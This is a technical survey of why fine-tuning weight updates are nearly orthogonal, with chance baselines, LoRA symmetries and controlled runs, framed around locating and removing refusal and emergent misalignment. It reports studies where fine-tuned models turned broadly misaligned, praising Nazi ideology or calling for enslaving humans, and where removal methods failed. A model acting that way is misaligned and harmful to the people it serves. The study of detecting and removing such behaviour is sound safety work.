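# Near-orthogonal fine-tuning updates and how alignment behaviours are stored in weights

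## Fine-tuning updates and the competing readings of their near-orthogonality

A fine-tuning update is the difference between a neural network's weights before and after extra training. Researchers who fine-tune one language model several times, even on the same data, usually find that the updates point in almost perpendicular directions. They call this near-orthogonality, and what it shows is open to dispute. It may only reflect a general property of very long lists of numbers. It may also mean that each training run built its own mechanism inside the model, or that several runs arrived at the same mechanism through different changes to the weights. The question matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make models behave as their developers intend, because developers instil much of that behaviour by fine-tuning and want to find it, copy it and, where it is bad, delete it.

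In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an image model on several tasks, starting from the same checkpoint each time. They found that the updates for different tasks were "typically close to orthogonal", though less so when the tasks were similar. They speculated that this near-orthogonality let them add several updates to one model with little interference.

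### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. Its weights are the stored numbers, often billions, that determine how each layer transforms its input. Most are arranged in large matrices. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, so they change from one prompt to the next while the weights stay the same. Much of the argument depends on the fact that two models with different weights can still produce similar activations on the same prompt.

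Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and continues its training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the dataset pairs prompts with answers to imitate. Training lowers the loss −log p(answer | prompt), so the model comes to give those answers a higher probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from two answers to each prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and its loss for a single pair is

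−log σ( β [ log( p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ] )

Here p₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the model before DPO, β is a scaling constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the frozen copy, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. Swapping the two answers makes the pair push the model in the opposite direction.

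Every run also involves random choices, chiefly the order of the examples and the initial values of any newly added weights. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Two runs that differ only in their seed train the model to do the same thing, so they are the natural baseline for comparing runs that train it to do different things.

Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrices and trains a small addition to each chosen matrix. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, write that addition as ΔW = (α/r)BA, where B is a tall matrix with r columns, A is a wide matrix with r rows, and α/r is a fixed scale. For a 768 × 768 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model, while A starts at random values. Many different pairs of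 factors give the same product, so a comparison between two runs has to use BA rather than B and A separately.

### The update and the cosine

Suppose a model had only three weights, with starting values (1.0, 2.0, −1.0). Run A ends at (1.2, 2.1, −1.2) and run B at (1.1, 2.2, −0.8). Subtracting the starting values gives the updates (0.2, 0.1, −0.2) for A and (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) for B. The cosine between them is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The inner product is 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the updates are perpendicular. A run C with the update (0.2, 0.2, −0.1) would have a cosine of 0.08 / 0.09 = 0.89 with A, since both updates have length 0.3. An update that exactly reversed A would have a cosine of −1 with it.

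Now suppose the model's output depends only on the sum of its first two weights. Runs A and B both raise that sum by 0.3, so they have the same effect on the output even though their updates are perpendicular.

To compare two updates to a real model, researchers either join the changes to all the matrices into one long vector and take a single cosine, or take a cosine for each matrix and average them. The single cosine gives more weight to the matrices that changed most, so the two methods can give different results.

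### The behaviours at issue

Refusal and learned preferences are two of the three kinds of behaviour that recur in this literature. Refusal is the tendency to decline harmful requests. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) summarises work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction in the activations that causally influences whether a model refuses. Learned preferences are tendencies to give one sort of answer over another, instilled by DPO and similar methods.

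Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions, most of them unrelated to code, up from 0% before fine-tuning. Some of those answers praised Nazi ideology or called for the enslavement of humans. Training on secure code did not cause this misbehaviour, nor did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Models trained to stop refusing comply with harmful requests but do not show the broad misbehaviour, whereas the insecure-code models still mostly refuse. A method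 that finds or repairs one of these conditions may therefore not work on the other.

Emergent misalignment is also sensitive to the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of that quick recovery disappeared when the researchers evened out the length of the responses. Any claim about how a model stores emergent misalignment therefore also depends on the data used.

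### Three readings of a right angle

Here, a mechanism is the internal computation that produces a behaviour. Researchers identify it by observing the effects of removing, adding or transferring it. The readings differ over what an angle between updates shows about mechanisms.

The geometry reading is the most deflationary. An update has millions or billions of entries, and two such lists drawn independently are almost always nearly perpendicular. If that is the whole explanation, runs that learned the same behaviour should show about the same cosine as runs that learned unrelated ones. For LoRA, *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.026 between the updates of two runs that differed only in seed, although the changes those updates made to the models' predictions correlated at 0.934. A LoRA update is a product BA, which responds only to the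 input directions in the rows of A. Because A is random and hardly moves during training, any two seeds give orthogonal updates "regardless of what they compute".

*Mostly Reading* (2026) compares 150 LoRA updates, each trained on a different document, and finds a mean cosine of 0.0066, an angle of about 89.6 degrees. This overlap is small but far larger than chance would produce. Random updates of the same shapes would have cosines scattered around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.00002, and even the least aligned of the 11,175 pairs was 192 of those standard deviations above zero. The updates therefore had something in common, but it was mostly not subject matter, since similarity between documents accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in how far the updates overlapped.

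A shared starting point could explain why the cosine between updates is slightly above chance. Kawamoto and colleagues analyse a simplified case where several runs train on one task from the same model. Let g be the gradient at the start, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. All the runs have the same g, and each moves at least partly downhill, so every update has a positive component along −g. If each update is scaled to length 1, their average is therefore a nonzero vector μ, and the expected cosine between two independent runs is the squared length of μ, which is positive. The proof holds g fixed and does not cover the end of a real training run, and the cosine for a single pair can still be negative. But it does show that a cosine slightly above chance can come from a shared initial gradient and need not reflect a shared mechanism.

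On the distinct-mechanisms reading, fine-tuning updates are nearly orthogonal because they rely on separate mechanisms in the model. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) argue for this in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*. They trained one LoRA update for each of three ways of multiplying (column by column, splitting a factor into parts, and rounding and then correcting), found cosines near zero between the updates, and offered this as geometric evidence that the methods are distinct inside the model. They also retrained each method with new seeds. In a model of 30 billion parameters, runs on the same method had a cosine of 0.26 and runs on different methods 0.11; in a model of 235 billion, the figures were 0.15 and 0.04. The gap shows that the training data influences the direction of the update. It is much weaker evidence for separate mechanisms, since two runs on the same method in the larger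 model were barely better aligned than two runs on different methods in the smaller one. Anyone who infers distinct mechanisms from a cosine of 0.11 therefore has to explain why a cosine of 0.15 between runs on the same method does not imply them too.

On the shared-mechanism reading, the runs produce the same internal computation through different weight changes, as runs A and B did in the three-weight model. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in a 4-billion-parameter model, trained twice on worked mathematics problems with different seeds. The cosine between the two updates was 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. Each update to a matrix can be split into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by strength. The strongest output directions of the two runs had an agreement of 0.99, but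 the strongest input directions had an agreement of only 0.07, which the researchers attribute to LoRA's randomly initialised A matrix. A model halfway between the two runs had almost the same loss as either, so the runs had in effect found the same solution.

In the same experiments, the DPO and SFT updates were also nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about 0.06, but these models did differ internally. In the late layers, the similarity between the activations of the DPO model and those of models trained by other methods fell to about 0.46, where 1 means identical structure. The loss function may not be the cause, because DPO also ran at a tenth of the learning rate and on about a fortieth of the data. But the cosine was almost the same, 0.07, for the models that reached the same solution, so the cosine alone could not have distinguished the two cases.

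The geometry reading is compatible with either of the other two, because it is a claim about the evidence, that the angle would be much the same whether or not the runs share a mechanism. The other two readings are claims about the model, and they can't both be true of the same pair of runs unless those runs share part of a mechanism.

### What hangs on it for a safety team

Suppose a team has one fine-tuned model that misbehaves and a collection of others it knows less about.

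| Task | If the angle is only geometry | If mechanisms are distinct | If one mechanism has many weight forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the behaviour from weights | A near-zero cosine with a known bad update clears no one | Each mechanism needs its own signature | Weight comparison misses cases that activations would reveal |
| Transfer a fix to another model | The angle gives no forecast; the team has to try it | A fix aimed at one run's machinery should fail on the next | A fix to activations may carry over where a weight edit does not |
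| Remove the behaviour | The angle does not guarantee that subtracting an update spares other abilities | The team can remove one mechanism and leave the rest, but must start again for each run | There is one target inside the model and many routes back to it |

Kawamoto and colleagues show that small cosines can be useful for detection. By comparing an unlabelled LoRA update with reference updates for the same task, they reliably identified which starting model the update came from. Their result doesn't establish that cosines can be used to detect whether an update makes a model refuse or misbehave.

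*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether misalignment could be removed by intervening on activations or on weights in a 14-billion-parameter model. Blocking a small set of activation directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%, while blocking an equally large random set left it at 27.5%. Applying the same block to the weight gradients made almost no difference (26.6% against 26.7%), though those runs trained fewer of the model's matrices. Editing the weights after training also failed. In the sharpest test, the same dose of injected activation brought the misbehaviour back in the edited model as produced it in the unedited one. This fits the shared-mechanism column, but all the edits after training relied on one way of translating activation directions into weights, and the block that worked also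 removed the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach.

Blocking a known internal route to misalignment may not work permanently either. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised changes to chosen internal features during fine-tuning, which suppressed emergent misalignment over one pass through the data. The misalignment returned with further passes, apparently in part through other directions in the same layer.

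### Observations that would separate the readings

The first test is to repeat the training with different seeds, because this is easy to run. If two runs on the same data are as close to perpendicular as two runs on different data, the angle carries no information about what the runs learned, and the geometry reading is correct. If the same-data cosine is reliably higher, the data affects the direction of the update, and runs that learned the same thing should be expected to show that cosine rather than 1. The behaviour also has to recur across seeds, because otherwise the runs did not learn the same thing. Betley and colleagues repeated some of their training with five seeds for a similar reason.

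Controls without alignment content guard against mistaking a property of all fine-tuning for a property of alignment. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared instruction training with training on Wikipedia articles, on Python code and on Wikipedia text with the words shuffled. The control for DPO used the same preference pairs but swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random half, which leaves no net preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the real DPO model picked the preferred answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, about chance. Yet the two updates had the same size and almost the same spread of strength across directions, so neither feature shows that a model has acquired preferences. The cosine has an advantage here because it keeps the sign, and a reversed preference should push the weights the opposite way.

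Testing the mechanism itself requires intervening in the model, which neither check does. Haseeb and Tahir intervened in three fine-tunes of the same 3-billion-parameter model, trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, by how far each head's fine-tuned output pushed the original model's activations towards a direction associated with misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three fine-tunes. Replacing the outputs of each fine-tune's own top five heads with the original model's outputs cut the share of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one. When they did the same with random sets of heads from the same layers, the shares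 averaged 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%.

They then moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tune into another. On average, the transplanted outputs restored between 0.59 and 1.19 times the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The transplants should have failed if each fine-tune had built entirely separate mechanisms. The result therefore supports a partly shared mechanism, though the test used only nine prompts. Each fine-tune may also have mechanisms of its own, since some misalignment remained in every model after the top five heads were removed. To determine what near-orthogonality between updates means, researchers would need to measure cosine similarity and run the transplant test on the same set of models, with repeated seeds.

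## What chance predicts for the angle between two updates

To interpret the cosine between two updates, we need to know what cosine to expect if they were unrelated. The simplest baseline treats each update as a random direction, with every direction equally likely. This isotropic case can be solved exactly, but real fine-tuning departs from it in several ways, each of which changes the baseline.

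### Two random directions

Take two random vectors u and v, each with n entries and each of length 1. Turn the coordinate axes so that u lies along the first one. The cosine between the vectors is then simply the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's coordinates add up to 1 and no axis differs from any other, so each square is 1/n on average. A coordinate is also as likely to be negative as positive. Therefore

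mean cosine = 0, standard deviation = 1/√n

With 100 entries a typical cosine is about 0.1 in size, and with a million entries about 0.001.

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) places u at the north pole of a sphere. In high dimensions, most of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so v almost certainly lies there too, nearly perpendicular to u. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that a quantity that depends only slightly on each of many random coordinates is rarely far from its average.

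The cosine z between two random vectors in n dimensions has a probability density proportional to (1 − z²)^((n−3)/2), which *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses as its baseline for comparing text representations. In three dimensions the exponent is 0, so every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. An update to an 896 × 896 weight matrix has 802,816 entries, so the exponent is about 401,000 and the density at a cosine of 0.05 is roughly 10⁻⁴³⁶ times the density at 0. More generally, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) prove in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that the probability of the angle differing from 90° by more than a fixed amount shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows.

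### The baseline for one small model

We can apply these formulas to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights that Altaf fine-tuned in several ways. The model has 24 layers, each with seven large matrices. Four belong to attention (query, key, value and output), and three (gate, up and down) belong to the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately. Altaf lists the matrices' shapes, which we can use to calculate the chance values.

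| Matrices | Shape | Entries n | 1/√n | Sum of 1/n over all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and output (48) | 896 × 896 | 802,816 | 0.00112 | 0.0000598 |
| Key and value (48) | 128 × 896 | 114,688 | 0.00295 | 0.0004185 |
| Gate, up and down (72) | 4864 × 896 or 896 × 4864 | 4,358,144 | 0.00048 | 0.0000165 |
| All 168 | | | | 0.0004948 |

For a single query matrix, then, chance cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.0011. For the average over all 168 matrices, the variances of independent cosines add, and dividing the sum by 168 divides its standard deviation by 168:

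√0.0004948 / 168 = 0.00013

The key and value matrices hold only 1.5% of the entries but account for 85% of that variance, because small matrices have the noisiest cosines and a plain average weights every matrix equally. Joining all the changes into one vector of about 358 million entries gives a chance standard deviation of 0.00005. A baseline therefore has to combine the matrices in the same way as the measurement.

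A cosine of 0.05 is far larger than chance predicts. It corresponds to an angle of 87.1 degrees, which looks perpendicular on a plot, but it lies 45 standard deviations above zero for one query matrix and nearly 380 for the average over the model.

How much agreement does 0.05 amount to? Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023), in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*, studied the cosine as a way to compare the effects of drugs on cells. If every vector is a shared part μ plus independent variation with total variance s², they find an expected cosine of about

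|μ|² / (|μ|² + s²)

A cosine of 0.05 would thus mean that the shared part carries 5% of each update's squared length, or 22% of its length, since √0.05 = 0.22. Averaging updates makes the shared part a larger fraction of the result, because the independent variation partly cancels. The expected cosine between the average of 20 such updates and the average of 20 others would be 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/20) = 0.51. Two updates 87 degrees apart, which is a cosine of 0.05, can therefore have a substantial direction in common. That direction need not be related to the behaviour, since a shared initial gradient would also produce one.

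The largest cosine expected by chance also grows with the number of comparisons. *Relevance Supervision* treats a cosine beyond three standard deviations as significant, because more than 99.7% of random pairs fall inside that range. But 150 updates form 11,175 pairs, so about 30 would fall outside it by chance. The limit formula of Cai and colleagues gives a largest cosine of nearly 4/√n among 150 random vectors. This is about 0.004 for a query matrix, still far below 0.05.

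### Why the entries overstate the dimensions

Real updates are not isotropic. In Altaf's instruction-tuning run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strongest singular direction of a matrix accounted for 4.2% of the update's squared length on average, compared with 0.6% for random noise. Training also starts from weights that already have structure, and gradients are likely to favour some directions over others regardless of the data. If unrelated runs vary mostly within the same restricted set of directions, the cosines between their updates will spread more widely than 1/√n.

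Smith and colleagues work out by how much. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the updates, which records how their entries vary together from one run to another. Its eigenvalues are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. The trace tr Σ is the sum of those variances, and tr(Σ²) is the sum of their squares. When the updates average to zero and no single direction dominates, the variance of the cosine is about tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)². This amounts to replacing the number of entries n with an effective dimension:

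d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²), standard deviation ≈ 1/√d_eff

The ratio is also called the participation ratio. It is 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and equals the full dimension when the variance is the same in every direction (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026).

Suppose half of the variance in a query matrix's update were spread evenly across 1,000 directions and the other half evenly across the remaining 801,816. The effective dimension would fall from 802,816 to about 4,000, and the chance standard deviation would rise from 0.0011 to 0.016. A cosine of 0.05 would then be 3 standard deviations from zero instead of 45. This covariance is invented, but it shows how easily the isotropic baseline can exaggerate how unusual a result is.

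Σ describes which directions recur across updates, so the singular values of one update, which describe how unevenly it spreads its strength, do not belong in this formula. If two updates each have a few dominant singular directions, chosen at random and independently, symmetry between the directions still makes the variance of their cosine exactly 1/n, however concentrated the singular values are. The concentration does change the shape of the distribution. For two large matrices with one singular direction each, the cosine is a product of two small random numbers, so it is usually closer to zero than an isotropic cosine but has more extreme values. It exceeds four standard deviations about a hundred times as often.

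So a concentrated spectrum widens the chance spread only when different runs concentrate on the same directions. Estimating Σ directly would take far more runs than anyone trains, because it has one row for every entry of the update. It is more practical to fine-tune the model on several unrelated datasets and measure the cosines between the resulting updates. Their average shows any part that all fine-tuning from that starting point shares, and their spread gives a rough estimate of 1/√d_eff.

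### Overlap between subspaces

Some studies compare the spaces that the strongest singular directions span, because two updates may use the same directions in different combinations. Let U and V each hold k perpendicular unit vectors in m dimensions. The subspace overlap is

‖UᵀV‖² / k

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 when the two spaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. For a random pair, each column of V has an expected squared projection of k/m onto the space of U. Adding up k columns and dividing by k leaves an expected overlap of k/m.

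Unlike the cosine, this measure is positive on average for random subspaces, by an amount that depends heavily on the shape of the matrix. Altaf uses the 16 strongest output directions. Their expected overlap by chance is 16/896 = 0.018 for query, output and down matrices, 16/4864 = 0.003 for gate and up, and 16/128 = 0.125 for key and value. The average over the seven types is 0.044, close to the 0.04 Altaf reports for random subspaces in this model. On the input side, every matrix has 896 or 4864 dimensions, and the average falls to 0.016. An average overlap of 0.04 would therefore be about what chance predicts for output directions, but more than twice what it predicts for input directions.

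If the two spaces have different sizes, a common convention is to divide by the smaller size, which makes the chance value the larger size divided by m. For an 8-dimensional space and a 64-dimensional one in 896 dimensions, this gives a chance value of 0.07. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of ratio in its null model of safety loss, where a random update has about d/n of its squared length in any fixed d-dimensional subspace.

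Unlike the cosine, the overlap also does not depend on sign. An update and its exact reverse span the same spaces, so their overlap is 1, even though one may undo what the other does.

### LoRA factors and their product

The reason for comparing LoRA updates by their product BA, and not by their factors, is a simple identity. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

so replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves the model unchanged. For r = 2, let G be a rotation by 90 degrees. The cosine between B and BG is then exactly 0, whatever B contains. Someone who compared only the B factors would conclude that two identical updates were perpendicular.

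Flipping the signs of both factors shows the problem in its simplest form. When r = 1, the update is b aᵀ, where b is the output direction and a the input direction, and the cosine between two such updates is

cos(b₁, b₂) × cos(a₁, a₂)

If the output directions have a cosine of 0.3 and the input directions have a cosine of 0.2, the updates have a cosine of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Negating both b₂ and a₂ leaves the second update unchanged, so although the factor cosines become −0.3 and −0.2, their product is still 0.06. LoRA cosines are often small because the product of two moderate cosines is small.

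*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that when the factors have two or more components, deleting one numbered component can change the product by almost any amount, depending on an arbitrary choice of how to write the factors. The lower limit is the product's smallest singular value, and there is no upper limit. "Component 3 carries the misbehaviour" is therefore a claim about the model only if its author has first fixed the factors in some principled way.

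The same freedom exists outside LoRA. Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so multiplying an attention head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c changes no output. Kim rescaled the heads of a trained text classifier in this way, then removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients. Rescaling didn't change the model's predictions, but it changed four of the 22 heads chosen for removal. Accuracy after removal was 50.92% with one set and 94.84% with the other. Some model-compression tools apply similar rescalings. If a publisher had scaled a model's query weights up by 5% and its key weights down to match, subtracting the original query weights would show an "update" of 5% of their size that has no effect on the outputs. For comparison, the real updates Altaf measured in seven released instruction-tuned models were between 1% and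 13% of the size of the weights.

There are two ways to avoid the arbitrary choice in LoRA. One is to compute everything from the product BA. *W2T* (2026) proves that equivalent factor pairs share singular directions and strengths, apart from harmless ambiguities such as paired sign flips. The other, used in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024), is to compare the spaces that the factors span, since multiplying by G does not change them.

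Neither remedy removes the influence of the starting values. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on classification and summarisation. When both runs used the same seed, their A matrices spanned very similar spaces, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of shared knowledge. With different seeds the similarity disappeared, even between two runs on the same task. The A matrices had looked alike because they started out identical and hardly changed in training. The B matrices were more alike across seeds than the A matrices.

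A shared start also changes what chance predicts for the product BA. If two updates have the same A, with r perpendicular rows of equal length, they can differ only in the r × m entries of B, where m is the number of outputs. For r = 8 and m = 896, the standard deviation of the cosine under chance is 1/√7168 ≈ 0.012, about ten times the isotropic value for the full matrix. A cosine of 0.03 between two tasks trained with the same seed would then be unremarkable.

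Different seeds can lower the cosine between two LoRA updates even when the runs' gradients agree. Suppose A stays at its random starting value and B takes a single step from zero. The update is then proportional to −G AᵀA, where G is now the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix. This keeps roughly the part of G that falls within A's r input directions and discards the rest. Two runs with the same gradient but independent A matrices keep different parts, so their expected cosine is only about r/d, where d is the number of inputs. For r = 8 and d = 896, this is 0.009. Two full fine-tuning runs with that same gradient would take identical first steps and have a cosine of 1. Real training takes many steps and A does move a little, so r/d is a guide rather than a limit. Still, a LoRA cosine near 0.01 is compatible with runs that received exactly the same training signal.

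### A ladder of baselines

No single chance value suits every purpose, so a careful study compares the cosine it measures with several chance values, each sharing more with the runs being studied than the last.

| Baseline | How to produce it | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Draw random matrices of the same shapes | The number of entries |
| Matched spectrum | Keep each update's singular values and randomise its singular directions | A few directions dominating each update |
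| Unrelated data | Fine-tune the same model with the same settings on data that has no bearing on the behaviour | Directions that any fine-tuning of this model favours |
| Same data, another seed | Repeat the run with a new data order and new starting values | The randomness of training |
| Same data, labels swapped | Keep the examples but reverse the labels in a random half | The examples themselves, apart from what the labels teach |

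An isotropic Gaussian baseline is very easy to exceed. In Altaf's runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, updates from unrelated datasets had cosines of only 0.002 to 0.006, yet these are 15 to 45 standard deviations above zero under this baseline. Exceeding it shows that the updates are not independent random directions, which is already expected of two runs from the same starting model.

Matching the spectrum guards against the heavier tails described above. It also separates the effect of an update's singular values from the effect of its directions, which Altaf tested on Qwen3-0.6B. The unmodified base model solved 59.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. Adding a random update with the same size and singular values as the model's real post-training update cut this to 5.8%, close to the 4.1% and 4.8% from two draws of Gaussian noise of the same size. The real update turns the same base model into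 a working assistant, so the spectrum alone produced none of the useful behaviour, which depended on the directions.

Most claims about alignment need a comparison with an update trained on unrelated data, which is the first baseline that involves any training. If two updates from refusal training have a cosine of 0.05, and one from refusal training and one from training on Wikipedia have the same cosine, the 0.05 isn't specific to refusal. Both comparisons have to use the same settings, including the learning rate, the number of steps and, for LoRA, whether the two runs share a seed.

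The cosine between runs that differ only in random seed gives a ceiling for judging runs with different goals. A cosine of 0.05 between two forms of misalignment would be weak agreement if repeated runs of one form reached 0.5, but close to the maximum expected if they reached only 0.06. Dividing by this ceiling makes results from different models and learning rates more comparable, although the ratio becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to chance.

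Training on the same prompts and answers may by itself align two updates. A run with swapped labels controls for this, which the other controls do not. If two correctly labelled runs agree more with each other than with the swapped run, the preference itself may explain the extra agreement. This comparison only works if all the runs share the same number of examples with each other. Altaf warns that this was not so in the DPO experiment, where the two correctly labelled runs had 16% of their preference pairs in common, while the swapped run reused every pair from the first.

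Most studies need more seeds than they have. Altaf's confidence intervals come from resampling the model's layers and, as Altaf points out, describe variation between layers within one run. They do not measure how much the result would change if someone retrained the models.

Every rung also assumes that the updates start from the same weights, which is worth checking even for official releases. Altaf found that the published instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, had a cosine of 0.00 with the main published base model, so the two did not share an initialisation. The tuned model had been trained from a checkpoint stored elsewhere. Subtracting the wrong base can make perpendicular updates look almost parallel. Suppose two fine-tunes have true updates that are perpendicular and about a tenth the size of the weights. If the same unrelated base is subtracted from both, the differences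 share a large common part, which is the gap between the true base and the wrong one. If the two bases are perpendicular and of similar length, the cosine between the supposed updates is about 0.995.

### Perpendicular updates with the same effect

All these baselines concern agreement between weights. In the earlier three-weight model, perpendicular updates had the same effect because the output depended only on a sum. Updates that change different layers can also have the same effect, as a two-layer model shows. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of activations, which then passes to the next layer. In this example, the list has three numbers and starts at (1, 2, 0). In the original model, the first layer adds nothing, and the second layer adds a tenth of the third number to the second number. Since the third number is 0, the model's output is (1, 2, 0).

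Update P changes only the first layer, which now adds half of the first number to the third. Update Q makes the same change to the second layer. The two updates have no changed weights in common, so every term in their inner product is 0, and the cosine is exactly 0.

With update P, the activations are (1, 2, 0.5) after the first layer. The second layer then adds a tenth of 0.5 to the second number, giving (1, 2.05, 0.5). With update Q, the first layer adds nothing and the second gives (1, 2, 0.5). P therefore changes the original output by (0, 0.05, 0.5), and Q changes it by (0, 0, 0.5). The cosine between these changes is 0.995. If the third number stood for a tendency to refuse, any later layer would receive almost the same signal from both, and a probe on the final activations would find the same refusal direction in both models.

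The two updates also affect each other when combined. Adding both to the original model gives (1, 2.05, 1), where the third number is twice what either update produces alone. Subtracting P from the model that contains Q gives (1, 1.95, 0), which removes the added behaviour almost completely. An update can therefore cancel another that is perpendicular to it, because the cosine compares the weights one position at a time and doesn't account for how activations pass between layers.

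## Measured angles between updates from controlled training runs

Few researchers have trained the comparison runs these baselines require. Altaf trained most of them on two small open models, using full fine-tuning rather than LoRA, so none of the resulting angles can come from LoRA's random starting matrices.

### Two models and four kinds of text

Altaf trained the base versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M separately on each of four datasets: 10,000 instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with each article's words shuffled. Shuffling keeps the vocabulary but leaves a model little to learn beyond word frequencies.

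For each model, these runs used the same optimiser settings and the same number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Each run made three passes through the data, with between 1.7 and 1.9 million tokens per pass. Because Python files are long, the code runs took about 700 optimiser steps, while the instruction runs took about 1,850. Altaf therefore added a code run that had as many steps as the instruction run and used about 2.6 times as many tokens.

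The instruction, Wikipedia and code runs were each repeated with a new seed and a new sample of data. The original and repeat runs had the same objective but few examples in common, so their updates are probably less similar than those from two runs on identical data would be.

### Repeated data and different data

The table gives the average cosine over all the attention and MLP matrices.

| Pair of runs | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M | Examples in common (Qwen) |
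|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, repeated | 0.189 | 0.420 | 19% |
| Wikipedia, repeated | 0.080 | 0.329 | 1% |
| Code, repeated | 0.083 | 0.337 | 6% |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.006 | 0.004 | – |
| Instructions and code | 0.003 | 0.004 | – |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.004 | 0.003 | – |
| Instructions and shuffled words | 0.002 | 0.001 | – |
| Wikipedia and shuffled words | 0.068 | 0.100 | 100% |

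On Qwen, repeating a run gives an angle of 79 to 85 degrees. Changing the kind of data gives 89.7 degrees or more, excluding the last row, where both runs use the same articles. The smallest cosine between repeats (0.080) is 13 times the largest between unrelated datasets (0.006). On SmolLM2 the ratio is about 80. The standard deviation expected by chance for the Qwen average is 0.00013, so every Qwen repeat is more than 600 standard deviations above zero.

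This rules out the strict form of the geometry reading, in which runs that learned the same thing align no better than runs that learned different things. A weaker form still holds, because two runs on Wikipedia text end up 85 degrees apart. An angle of 85 degrees is therefore not evidence that two runs learned different things.

Some of the agreement may come from examples that both runs saw. If every example adds an equally long contribution to the update, perpendicular to all the others, then two runs of the same size that share a fraction s of their examples will have a cosine of s. The instruction runs on Qwen shared 19% of their examples and had a cosine of 0.189, so shared examples could explain all of it. The Wikipedia runs shared only 1% of their examples but had a cosine of 0.080, which is more than shared examples can explain.

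The scrambled articles help separate the effect of the text itself from the effect of what it teaches. On SmolLM2, updates from two runs on different articles in normal word order were much more similar (0.329) than updates from two runs on the same articles when one run used a scrambled version (0.100). On Qwen, the two figures are too close to tell apart.

The choice of model made more difference than the choice of dataset. Scrambling the words on SmolLM2 left a cosine of 0.100, higher than the cosine for an ordinary repeat of the Wikipedia or code run on Qwen. A threshold for "the same objective" set on one model would therefore misclassify runs on the other. Altaf does not explain the difference between the models.

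Subspace overlap separates the datasets less sharply than cosine similarity does. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix. On Qwen, the overlap was 0.26 to 0.32 between repeated runs and 0.20 to 0.22 between runs on different datasets (instructions, Wikipedia and code), against 0.04 for random subspaces. On SmolLM2, it was 0.34 to 0.51 between repeated runs and 0.12 to 0.13 between runs on different datasets, against 0.02 for random subspaces. So two updates with a cosine of 0.003 can write to many of the same output directions. Altaf attributes this to directions that fine-tuning uses regardless of the data.

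### Real and swapped preferences

The DPO runs started from the instruction-tuned Qwen model and used 10,000 preference pairs. Altaf trained two real runs, with different seeds and samples, and a control on the first run's pairs, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped in a random half of them.

| Pair of runs | Subspace overlap | Cosine | Preference pairs in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| First real run and second real run | 0.28 | 0.084 | 16% |
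| First real run and swapped control | 0.27 | 0.040 | 100% |
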